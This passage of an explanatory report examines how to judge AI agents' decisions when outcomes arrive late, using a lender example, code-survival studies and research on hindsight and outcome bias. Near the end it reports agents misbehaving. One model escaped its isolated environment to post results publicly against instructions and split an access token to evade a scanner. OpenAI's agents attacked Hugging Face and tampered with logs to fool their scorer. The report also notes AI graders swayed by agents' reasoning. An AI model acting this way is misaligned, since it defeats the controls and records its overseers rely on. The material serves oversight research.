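Replay has a more basic limit when outcomes arrive late. The simulated shop shows whether a refund was right as soon as the run ends, and software can restore the shop exactly. The lender can replay an application with the payslip read correctly and see that the agent would have offered a smaller loan, but it can't replay the borrower's next 12 months. To estimate whether the borrower would have repaid the smaller loan, the lender would have to combine the replay with the default rates of similar borrowers who received smaller loans.

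### When several steps share the cause

The failed runs in ReplayRCA had a median of 59 steps, and there were five that no model could repair with one action. One likely reason is that some runs contain several independent mistakes. Suppose the lender's agent misreads a wage and also overlooks an existing debt, and either mistake alone would lead it to approve a loan that it should refuse. The agent would still approve the loan if only one mistake were corrected, so a test that changes one step at a time would find no cause.

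Sometimes several people or agents could each have stopped a mistake. Suppose one agent reads the payslip, a second checks whether the applicant can afford the loan, and an employee gives final approval. If the first agent misreads the wage and the others miss the error, a better decision by any one of the three would have prevented the loan. Each of them is a cause, so their shares should not be expected to add up to 100%.

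One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, from game theory. The analyst corrects the mistakes in every possible order and averages the difference each correction makes when its turn comes. Canale and Soulis describe a method by Shah (2026) that uses Shapley values for the steps of an agent's run, though Shah has tested it only on synthetic models. If there are two mistakes, each gets half the credit whether correcting either one is enough to change the outcome or both need correcting. The lender would have to respond differently in these two cases, so it should keep the results of the separate replays as well as the shares.

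Human approval is especially hard to assess. An employee who approves 200 files a day may barely read them, and even a careful one may see only the agent's summary. If the summary gives the wrong wage, the employee may reasonably approve the loan. The lender can estimate the effect of approval by putting known errors into test files: if employees catch 30% of them, approval would stop about 30% of similar mistakes. The lender should test files that include the original payslip separately from files with only the summary, because a low score on the summaries alone would be the fault of the process rather than the employees.

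### From a bug fix to the change that introduced it

The best public evidence on late outcomes of agents' decisions comes from software. Open-source projects keep a dated history of every change to their code, and each recorded change is called a commit. The history includes bug fixes and reverts, which undo earlier changes. Developers usually propose one or more commits together in a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Public databases also record when many security flaws were disclosed.

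The SZZ algorithm, named after the researchers Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, works backwards from a bug fix. It has four steps:

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, for instance because its message says so or cites a bug report.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or altered.
3. Look up which earlier commit last changed each of those lines. A standard tool called git blame does this.
4. Treat those commits as suspects, after removing impossible ones, such as any made after somebody reported the bug.

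Suppose an agent writes a line in March that converts a yearly salary to a monthly one by dividing it by 10. In June a developer corrects the 10 to 12. The SZZ algorithm finds that the March commit last changed the line, and correctly traces the bug to the agent. But if someone had renamed a variable on that line in May, the basic version of SZZ would wrongly trace the bug to the May commit.

Such errors are common. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) collects estimates of them from earlier research. Looking up the last change to a line finds the commit that introduced a piece of code only 75% to 91% of the time. Tracking individual words and symbols raises this to between 94.5% and 99.2%. Up to 15% of bug fixes also include unrelated changes, so SZZ may flag commits that had nothing to do with the bug.

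SZZ also misses bugs when the fix only adds lines, because it has no old line to look up. This can happen when an agent forgets to check for a missing payslip. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a test on the Linux kernel and another dataset, discusses such "ghost commits" as one source of missed cases. It also found that the basic version flagged nearly two commits per fix on average, and that a version that flags only one had the best balance between finding true causes and avoiding false ones. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) compared the variants with causes that developers had identified, and for some fixes every variant failed.

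Even a correct match shows only where a bug entered the code, not whether the decision to write that code was poor. A line of code can work for a year and then fail because another company changes its software. SZZ is therefore useful for finding cases to review, but a lender or software company shouldn't treat its output as a list of bad decisions.

### What happens to agents' code after merging

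Much of the research on agents' code uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) used it to count fixes. They took merged pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars (a rough measure of popularity on GitHub) and searched the 30 days after each merge for a bug fix that changed at least one of the same files.

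This search found a possible fix for 22.9% of the agents' pull requests. But developers often fix something else in the same file, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether each fix corrected the original change. Two people labelled 50 pairs of changes and possible fixes, and an AI model judged the other 4,716. Only 4.5% of the pull requests had a verified fix. Counting every later fix to the same file would have overstated this share about fivefold.

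The comparison between agents and people covered a shared period containing 2,012 pull requests by agents and 4,063 by humans. Verified fixes followed 3.68% of the agents' pull requests and 2.34% of the humans'. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is good evidence that agents' changes attract more early fixes, but weaker evidence that they contain more bugs, because 69.6% of the fixes to agents' code came from the same agent that wrote it. If an agent makes fixing easy, developers may correct small faults that they would have tolerated in a colleague's code.

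In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab (2026) studied how long agents' code stayed unmodified. For at least five months, they followed the lines that 2,802 pull requests added to 215 projects in AIDev. When they compared code within projects and gave each pull request equal weight, the hazard ratio was 0.83, meaning that at any given time an agent's line was about 17% less likely to be modified than a human's.

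Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines for up to a year and separated corrections from other changes. Their results and several others appear in the review by Rahman and colleagues, which also covers studies by Popescu and colleagues and by Kraishan. The comparisons are:

| Study | Sample | Follow-up | Comparison | Result for agents' code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
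| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 2,012 agent and 4,063 human pull requests | 30 days | Human changes in the same projects | More verified fixes (odds ratio 1.62) |
| Rahman and Shihab | 1,470 agent and 1,332 human pull requests | At least 5 months | Human lines in the same projects | Modified later (hazard ratio 0.83) |
| Xia and Miller | Lines added in 182 projects | Up to a year | Human lines in the same projects | No clear difference in all changes (1.11), but more corrections (1.49) |
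| Popescu and colleagues | Commits by five agents and by humans | 3 days to 3 weeks | Human commits, though not clearly within projects | Lines survived less often, by a small margin |
| Kraishan | Pull requests by several agents | 90 days | Human pull requests in the same projects | No agent's code changed more often than humans' |

All five measure what happened after merging, so they are evidence about late outcomes. But three weeks is a short follow-up for software that may run for years, and most of the outcomes are only indirect signs of quality. Developers change good code to add features, and they sometimes leave bad code alone because nobody uses it or because they are afraid to change it. A verified fix is the clearest sign of a mistake among these measures.

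Agents' work can look good by one measure and poor by another. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that new files from agents were next modified after a median of 0.88 days, compared with 23 days for new files from humans. These early edits may be further steps in building a feature rather than signs of poor work, since a developer who uses an agent may ask it to build the feature in several quick steps.

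### Why the studies disagree

Rahman and colleagues tested how much the results depend on such choices by analysing the lines from *Will It Survive?* in 88 ways. They looked closely at the difference between agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot in this data, and Devin, which works more independently. The supervised agents' code lasted longer than human code in nearly all the analyses, though the size of the gap varied.

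The result for Devin depended on the method of analysis. When the analysts compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines in the same project often change together. When the analysts accounted for this, only three of the 22 still showed a difference, which is no more than chance would produce. None showed a difference when the analysts compared Devin's code with human code within the same projects.

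Projects often contain copies of other people's code, which can distort the results because developers replace these copies all at once. In this sample, such copies made up 34.1% of the human lines but under 4% of the agents' lines. Including them raised the share of human lines that developers modified from 30.1% to 50.3%, which made the agents look much better by comparison.

Another mistake came from an automatic search for the reasons behind changes. The keyword "auth", meant to find work on authentication, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits, so agents' code seemed to need far more preventive maintenance than human code. When Rahman and colleagues compared several classifiers with 618 human labels, AI models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other, and keyword rules did much worse. They also repeated Xia and Miller's method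 on this data, and whether they too found more corrections depended on the classifier.

It can also be unclear who wrote the code. In a check of 325 pull requests that AIDev credits to agents, people had made the substantive changes in 6.2%. Leaving these out barely changed the main result, but a company should check such labels before using them to judge a particular agent.

### A company that doubled its output

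*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It mainly compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, allowing for changes among colleagues over the same months.

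Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, which is 2.09 times its earlier level. The researchers' more cautious estimate of the increase associated with AI use is 1.46 times. Reverts did not become a larger share of the company's pull requests. Within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

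These late outcomes make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. But the number of problems can grow even when their share stays flat or falls. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. If a developer used to have 2 reverts in 100 pull requests, that would become 2.8 in 180. The share falls from 2% to about 1.6%, but the company has 40% more reverts to deal with.

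Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose even faster, by 2.6 times. The company's data don't show whether developers finally had time to fix a backlog of old bugs, which would be good news, or had to fix new ones that AI introduced as they produced code more quickly.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may have gone unnoticed for longer. He and colleagues warn that reverts and early fixes don't capture production failures or problems with maintaining the code. They can't rule out a decline in quality that takes longer to appear.

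### A stricter early grade

METR (2026) ran a study that looks similar but has no follow-up. METR asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 pull requests written by AI. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a program checks whether an agent has fixed a real software problem. The maintainers didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each change.

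Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the automated check, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. The adjustment matters because they accepted only 68% of a sample of human changes that the projects had already merged. On METR's adjusted scale, the automated pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate. Some rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Unlike most human developers, the agents couldn't respond to reviewers' comments.

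The maintainers' grades were better than the program's, but they were still first grades, because nobody used the code to see what happened. Nobody will ever learn how the changes they rejected would have turned out. To test whether stricter review predicts later trouble, a company could have reviewers grade a random sample of changes after merging them, hide the grades from the developers who maintain the code, and count verified fixes over the following year.

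## Judging a past decision without being misled by its outcome

After the lender has traced a default to an approval, someone still has to decide whether the approval was a mistake. That person usually knows that the loan defaulted, which can distort their judgement in two ways.

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias makes people judge a decision by its result even when they know exactly how risky it was. Suppose an AI agent approves a borrower whose file suggests a 4% chance of default, and he falls ill and stops paying. A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the file pointed to a risk of 15%. A reviewer with outcome bias accepts the 4% figure but still marks the approval down. Recording the estimated risk on the day of the decision gives the lender some protection against hindsight bias but none against outcome bias.

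### Why the past looks predictable

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested hindsight bias on students in Israel. The students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group saw a list of four possible outcomes without learning which had happened. Four other groups read the same account with one of the outcomes added as the true ending. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

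In one version of the experiment, students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, people rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The students weren't necessarily wrong to change their estimates, since learning who won a war can teach people something about such wars. Fischhoff therefore asked another set of students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. A third set guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. This last task is close to a reviewer's, because the reviewer has to work out how a case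 looked to an agent that couldn't know the outcome.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated, on a seven-point scale, the relevance of the fact that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Those who read that the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a borrower defaulted might focus on one late rent payment that would have looked trivial if the borrower had repaid the loan.

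People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events on the trips. When the same people later tried to recall their estimates, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. The lender therefore can't rely on its staff to remember how risky a loan seemed a year ago.

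*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats the bias as a form of overconfidence in which people underestimate how much they have to learn. If every loan default looks obvious afterwards, the lender will blame the agent for carelessness and may never ask whether its own risk estimates are too low.

### When the odds are known

Baron and Hershey tried to isolate outcome bias by telling people the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. When his doctor chose to operate and the operation worked, the students gave the choice an average rating of 0.85. When the patient died, they gave the same choice an average of −0.05.

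The researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should affect the ratings. Seven said no, though they had rated the successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four showed the bias.

Another experiment used gambles so that the students had no reason to suspect hidden information. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The wheel's result also affected their ratings when he took the $200, which scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost but only 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, if the lender funds some refused applicants at random, reviewers who learn that an applicant repaid may mark down a sensible refusal.

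In the last experiment, a good result made students trust the worse decision-maker. They imagined a classmate drawing twice, each time from either an ordinary pack of cards, half of it red, or a mystery pack with an unknown mix. A red card won $20 for both of them. In one version, the classmate drew a black card from the mystery pack and then sensibly switched to the ordinary one, because the black card suggested that the mystery pack had fewer red cards. In another version, the classmate drew a red card from the mystery pack and also switched, even though the red card suggested that the mystery pack was better. The sensible classmate lost both draws, and the other won both. After the wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After the losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

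### Doctors, jurors and judges

Experts are also misled by outcomes. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that kept the care the same but changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, or the reverse. The anaesthetists rated the same care as less appropriate when the injury was permanent.

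The study checked a real re-grading programme. Since 1985, American anaesthetists had been studying closed malpractice claims to find out what caused the injuries and how often substandard care contributed. According to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, the results depended on independent reviewers' judgement, so the investigators tested the reviewers.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied negligence, which requires a court to judge someone's precautions by what that person knew before the harm. They showed 76 students a slide show about a city with a new drawbridge. One group saw a planning committee deciding whether to pay an operator in winter, when ice and debris might collect under the bridge and cause a flood. The other group saw a trial held after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery.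 The evidence was otherwise nearly the same. In the planning group, 24% wanted to hire the operator, while 56.9% of the trial group thought the city should have hired one (Temple Law, *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*).

Professional judges may not be much better at avoiding hindsight bias. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* found the bias in judges who considered a criminal case, although earlier evidence on judges was sparse and inconsistent.

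The same mistake could affect the lender. Suppose it costs $40 to confirm a payslip with an employer, one application in 500 contains a forgery, and each forgery costs the lender $8,000. Confirming every payslip would save an average of $16 per application, less than the $40 it costs, so it is reasonable for the agent to skip the check. But a reviewer who has just seen a forgery might feel that the rate is closer to one in 50. The check would then seem to save $160 per application, and the agent would look careless for skipping it.

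### How well the findings have held up

Baron and Hershey's first experiment was small, and each student saw both endings of a case, which could have suggested that the ending was supposed to matter. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). People rated the doctor's choice 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the choice, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90. The bias was stronger than in the original, though the sizes are hard to compare because the designs differed.

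Only 44 people in the new study said that outcomes should not count, and even they rated the choice higher when the operation succeeded. The lender shouldn't assume that its reviewers agree that outcomes should be ignored, or that those who agree can ignore them. Aiyer and colleagues had no group that judged the decision without being told an outcome, so their results don't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

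Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three. A 2021 study of 890 people found a clear bias, but two later studies, including the preprint *Hindsight Bias*, did not. The wider research gives the bias more support. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, cites one analysis that combined 122 studies and another that combined 95. The bias seems to be real, but its size depends on the people and the task, so the lender would benefit from measuring it in its own reviewers.

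The lender could use Caplan and colleagues' method to measure how often an outcome changes its reviewers' verdicts. It makes two copies of 100 old files, marks one copy of each as a default and the other as repaid, and divides the copies among its reviewers so that nobody sees the same file twice. If the reviewers fail 35% of the files marked as defaults and 15% of those marked as repaid, the outcome has changed their verdict in about 20 cases out of 100. The lender must keep these invented outcomes out of its real records.

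### What reduces the bias

Kamin and Rachlinski review earlier studies in which researchers tried to reduce hindsight bias by warning people about it, urging them to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers. None of these methods worked. Asking people to imagine other ways the case might have ended reduced the bias in some studies but did not remove it.

In Kamin and Rachlinski's slide-show trial, the judge warned some of the students about hindsight and told them to consider other outcomes, but the instructions made no significant difference. This is only weak evidence that such instructions don't work, because each group had about 25 students. A study of that size would miss a fall of 20 percentage points in findings of negligence about 70% of the time.

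Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, are more positive about earlier attempts, noting that such strategies have worked in various areas. Aiyer and colleagues also cite a 2016 study in which outcome bias fell after researchers drew attention to the decision-makers' intentions. A reviewer could get a similar benefit by reading the agent's reasons for approving a loan before finding out how the loan turned out, although those reasons can mislead too.

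Hiding the outcome is the most reliable remedy. Courts can rarely hide it, because jurors know there would be no trial if nothing had gone wrong. The lender has thousands of files and most of its loans ended well, so it can easily hide how any one of them turned out.

### Grading a decision twice

The lender can separate the decision from its outcome by recording two scores:

1. A member of staff who won't grade the case rebuilds the file as it stood on the day of the decision. It contains the documents as the agent saw them, the lending policy in force and a list of the checks that the agent could have made, with the cost of each.
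2. The lender mixes files of defaulted loans with files of loans that were repaid.
3. A reviewer scores each decision without knowing the outcome, gives reasons and estimates the chance of default. Nobody can change this blind score afterwards.
4. The lender reveals the outcome and anything it has learned since.
5. The reviewer records a second score beside the first and names the fact that justifies any difference.

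The first step needs care because a file can reveal the outcome. A letter from a debt collector is an obvious clue, but the list of checks can also be one. If it mentions confirming payslips only in cases where the payslip turned out to be forged, reviewers will soon notice. The lender should therefore use the same list for every file. It can also test for clues by asking reviewers to guess which loans defaulted. If they guess much better than the lender's own risk model, the files probably still contain clues.

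Including cases that turned out well keeps reviewers from knowing how each case ended, and it also catches bad decisions that happened to turn out well. Suppose the lender reviews 150 of its 300 defaulted loans and 150 of the 5,700 that did not default. On the earlier figures, accurate reviewers would find about 45 unsound approvals among the defaults and 17 among the others. To estimate the total, the lender multiplies the first count by 2 and the second by 38, which gives about 740, close to the true number of 750 in that example. Without this weighting, the lender would conclude that about 21% of its approvals were unsound, when the true share was 12.5%.

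The two scores might look like this, with 5 as the best:

| What happened | Blind score | What the lender learned later | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower fell ill and defaulted | 4 | Nothing that bears on the decision | 4 |
| Borrower defaulted after using a forged payslip | 4 | Bank statements in the file showed much smaller wage payments | 2 |
| Borrower repaid, although the agent misread his salary | 1 | He had inherited money | 1 |

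In the forged payslip case, the blind reviewer had the same bank statements and also missed the problem, which suggests the mistake was easy to make. The lender would lose this information if the second score replaced the first. The remedy may be to compare payslips with bank statements automatically, since a more careful reader might still overlook the difference.

The procedure is slow, and reconstructing what the agent could easily have found out involves some guesswork. But the lender doesn't have to use it on every loan, because a few hundred files are enough to show whether its reviewers' ordinary verdicts are badly biased.

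### Scoring stated probabilities

If the agent states a probability of default when it approves each loan, the lender can check those forecasts without asking anyone for an opinion. The standard measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result:

B = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the stated probability that loan i will default, and oᵢ is 1 if it defaulted and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 4% scores 0.0016 if the borrower repays and 0.9216 if the borrower defaults.

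That second score looks terrible, although the forecast may have been exactly right. The Brier score is as unfair as any other verdict based on one outcome, and it becomes useful only over many loans. If the true chance of default is p and the agent states f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The agent can't reduce the first part, which comes from luck. The second part is zero only when the stated probability is correct, so exaggerating or playing down the risk worsens the agent's score in the long run.

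A calibration check compares the stated probabilities with how often defaults happened. For the lender's 6,000 loans, with invented forecasts:

| Stated chance of default | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 40 | 2% |
| 4% | 2,000 | 80 | 90 | 4.5% |
| 6% | 2,000 | 120 | 170 | 8.5% |

The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.0470. That is only slightly better than the 0.0476 a forecaster would have scored by giving every loan a 4% chance of default without reading any of the files. The gap is small partly because luck makes up most of the score when defaults are rare.

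The calibration table shows that 50 of the 60 unexpected defaults were among the loans the agent considered riskiest. If the loans are independent, chance could easily produce 90 defaults where the lender expected 80, but it would almost never produce 170 where the lender expected 120. The mistake also affected the agent's decisions, because the lender earns $600 on a repaid loan and loses $8,000 on a default. At those figures, a loan with a 6% risk makes a small profit on average, while one with an 8.5% risk loses $131.

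Good calibration isn't enough. If 5% of all loans default, an agent that predicts a 5% risk for every loan is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a safe borrower from a risky one. Measures of calibration and of how well the agent tells borrowers apart also don't cover the loans it refused.

### When the outcome is good evidence

The case for considering outcomes is stronger than the experiments might suggest. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts exclude evidence of outcomes too often. Its main example is *Sherrod v. Berry*, in which a police officer shot and killed a driver who had reached into his coat. The officer said the movement looked like a grab for a weapon, but the driver was unarmed. A majority of the appeals court ruled that the jury should not consider that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it. The dissenting judges thought this fact could help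 the jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer.

The essay proposes a test that works for agents too. An outcome is evidence to the extent that it is more likely under one account of the case than under the other. In the lender example, a default is three times as likely after an unsound approval (12%) as after a sound one (4%), so a single default raised the chance that the approval was unsound from 12.5% to 30%.

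Repetition makes the evidence much stronger. Suppose the agent treated overtime pay as permanent salary in 50 approvals, and eight of those loans defaulted when the lender expected two. If the method was either sound in all 50 cases or unsound in all 50, and the defaults were independent, the chance that it was unsound rises from 12.5% to about 96%. A reviewer who read the files one at a time without the outcomes might have approved of every decision, especially if they also thought overtime was reliable income.

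Outcomes matter most when the record is poor, as in the dispute over the Medicare portal, where outsiders had no logs showing how the agent got in. But even with a complete transcript, outcomes help people decide where to look. Baron and Hershey point out that people don't usually set up an inquiry into a policy that turned out well. The lender may compare a payslip with the bank statements only after a default, and then discover that the agent could have detected a forgery. A reviewer who didn't know the outcome might never think of that check.

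These arguments justify revealing the outcome eventually, but not before the first score. Scoring the decision once before the outcome is revealed and again afterward gives the lender an opinion that the outcome can't have influenced, and still lets the lender learn from the outcome. *Hindsight Evidence* itself accepts that outcomes can prejudice a jury and discusses splitting a trial into stages as one remedy.

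### AI graders

The lender is unlikely to pay people to read thousands of files twice, so it will probably use AI models for much of the grading. Models learn from human writing, which contains many judgments made in hindsight, so they may have picked up the same biases. The lender should test the models for these biases before relying on their grades.

This test is easier to run on a model than on people. Many of Baron and Hershey's students remembered their first rating of a case and repeated it when they saw the other ending, which probably hid some of the bias. A fresh copy of a model has no memory of earlier ratings, so the lender can give one copy a file that ends in default, another the same file ending in repayment, and a third the file with no ending. If the grader fails 13% of decisions when it sees no ending, 11% when it sees a repayment and 30% when it sees a default, then most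 of the distortion comes from seeing bad outcomes.

Removing the outcome from the file doesn't help if the grader learned it in training. Suppose the agent lent to employees of a large retailer that collapsed six months later. A grader whose training data include news of the collapse may think the loans were obviously risky. The lender could use an older model whose training data end before the collapse, but that model may be a worse grader. It could also change the retailer's name, though other details might identify the company. For ordinary borrowers, whose defaults never make the news, the main danger is that the lender has trained the grader on its own loan outcomes, so it should keep the loans it wants to re-grade out of that training.

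AI graders can also be too easily persuaded by the agent they are judging. METR found this in its August 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts, so they used AI models to analyse them. These models were similar to the ones that had carried out the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysis and that "the dominant thing was it was very credulous", according to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express.

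Code words the agents used, such as "ResetNexus" and "poisoned", also often confused the AI reviewers' analysis. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on the investigation, said that no single AI could read all the data, so each might form a wrong impression and pass it on to the researchers. He called the AI reviewers "a little bit sloppy". These are the investigators' impressions from a rushed project, and they don't establish how often AI graders make such mistakes. But Anthropic had a similar problem when it gave too much weight to Claude's statements that the systems it attacked were simulated.

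Hiding the outcome would not have solved this problem, because the misleading material was in the transcript. To address this, the lender can have one copy of the grader judge only the agent's actions and its tools' results, while another also reads the agent's reasoning. The reasoning is still useful because it may show that the agent noticed a warning sign and ignored it. The lender should also prefer a grader from a different developer, since a model similar to the agent may accept the same bad arguments.

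Even a record of actions may be unreliable if the agent can alter it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to trick the program that scored them. The grader should therefore use logs that the agent has no permission to edit.

The lender can measure how easily explanations mislead its grader by planting errors. It could take 100 files in which the agent misread a wage and have the grader score each one twice, once with a confident explanation of the wrong figure and once without. If the grader catches 80 of the errors without the explanation and only 50 with it, the explanations are making it miss errors, and people should read every case in which the two scores differ.

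## Using late verdicts to train agents

Once reviewers have graded the lender's old decisions, the lender can use the verdicts to improve the agent. The mildest way is to add a past mistake to the tests that the next version must pass. The most forceful is to train the agent to make whatever decisions led to good outcomes. More forceful methods need less human work per case and can find improvements that nobody thought of, but they pass on more of the verdicts' faults to the agent.

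### From a new test to a direct reward

After discovering that the agent misread weekly wages, the lender could add some of the misread payslips to its tests. These test cases would only affect whether the lender releases the next version, without changing the agent itself.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this with a model built to work alone for long periods. During internal use, the model began to misbehave in ways that earlier tests had not caught. In one case, it had found a better way to train a small language model and was told to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another case, a scanner stopped it from using an access token, which works like a password, so it split the token into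 two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. According to OpenAI, doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. When it replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI may have judged it leniently because nothing happened. OpenAI gives no catch rates, so it is hard to tell how much the safeguards improved.

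A day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. That attack began in a test environment, whereas these safeguards covered internal use. Still, tests built from past failures can cover only the kinds of failure that somebody has noticed.

Users' later reactions can help a company notice more of its agents' mistakes. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models search old ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset or frustrated. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in those conversations. In one, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, although the user might have meant only certain cells. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the macro and lost data. Sheahan uses the change in mood to choose conversations for review, not as a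 training target. This is wise because a model rewarded for keeping people happy could learn to flatter them.

The lender can also change the agent's instructions. If the agent treats overtime pay as permanent salary, the lender could tell it to count only overtime that the applicant has earned for at least a year. The change takes minutes, anyone can read the new rule, and the lender can easily remove it. But the agent may not follow the rule, especially late in a long run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions at that stage.

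The lender can also train the agent on corrected examples. To make one, an employee takes an old file and writes the decision the agent should have made, which the agent then learns to imitate. This works well for misread payslips, because the correct wage is in the file. A default doesn't show what the correct decision was. The lender might have done better to refuse the loan or make it smaller, or the approval may have been right and the default bad luck. The lender should therefore choose examples using the reviewers' blind scores and any facts that came to light later.

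A reward model is an AI model that scores an agent's behaviour during training. Developers use one because training can involve far more attempts than people could grade. The reward model learns from a limited number of human ratings and then scores new attempts. If the lender retrains it on late verdicts, each verdict influences the scores of many similar decisions, and so does any bias in the verdicts.

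Finally, the lender could use the outcome itself as the reward, for example plus $600 for a repaid loan and minus $8,000 for a default. This avoids reviewers' biases, but the agent would need a great many loans to learn from because each result depends so much on luck. The lender would also have to be sure that the reward measures what the lender wants.

### Why old decisions are hard to learn from

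In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks and receives a score, or reward, for each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers usually let a model try the same task several times and compare the results. The lender gets only one attempt per applicant, because it can't approve someone, wait a year, and then go back and refuse them. It also has only 300 defaults to learn from, and few or no outcomes for applicants it refused.

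Each run also has only one outcome. If the agent misread a wage at step 12 of 60, a simple training method responds to the bad outcome by making all 60 actions less likely, including the 59 sensible ones. Over thousands of runs, the sensible actions will also appear in successful runs and become more likely again, but the lender may not have thousands of relevant runs. Replaying a run with one step changed can help identify which step caused the bad outcome, though it takes more computing for every case.

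By the time the outcomes arrive, the lender may have a new version of the agent that would have acted differently. Developers correct for this with the importance ratio, the same weighting that off-policy evaluation uses to compare agents:

ρₜ = π_new(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is what the agent had seen by step t, and aₜ is what it did next. The ratio compares how likely the new and old versions are to take that action. The weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios for all its steps.

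Small differences between versions compound over a long run. Suppose the old version was equally likely to recheck a document or move on at every step, while the new version rechecks 60% of the time. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 for rechecking and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for moving on. Over 100 steps, these ratios multiply to a weight of 0.13 for a run with 50 rechecks and 7.5 for a run with 60. The second run counts about 58 times as much as the first, although the agent behaved almost the same way in both.

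A few heavily weighted runs therefore dominate the result. Statisticians measure the loss by asking how many equally weighted runs would be as informative. In this example, the answer for 1,000 old runs is 1,000 ÷ 1.04ᵀ, where T is the number of steps:

| Steps in each run | 1,000 old runs are worth about |
|---|---|
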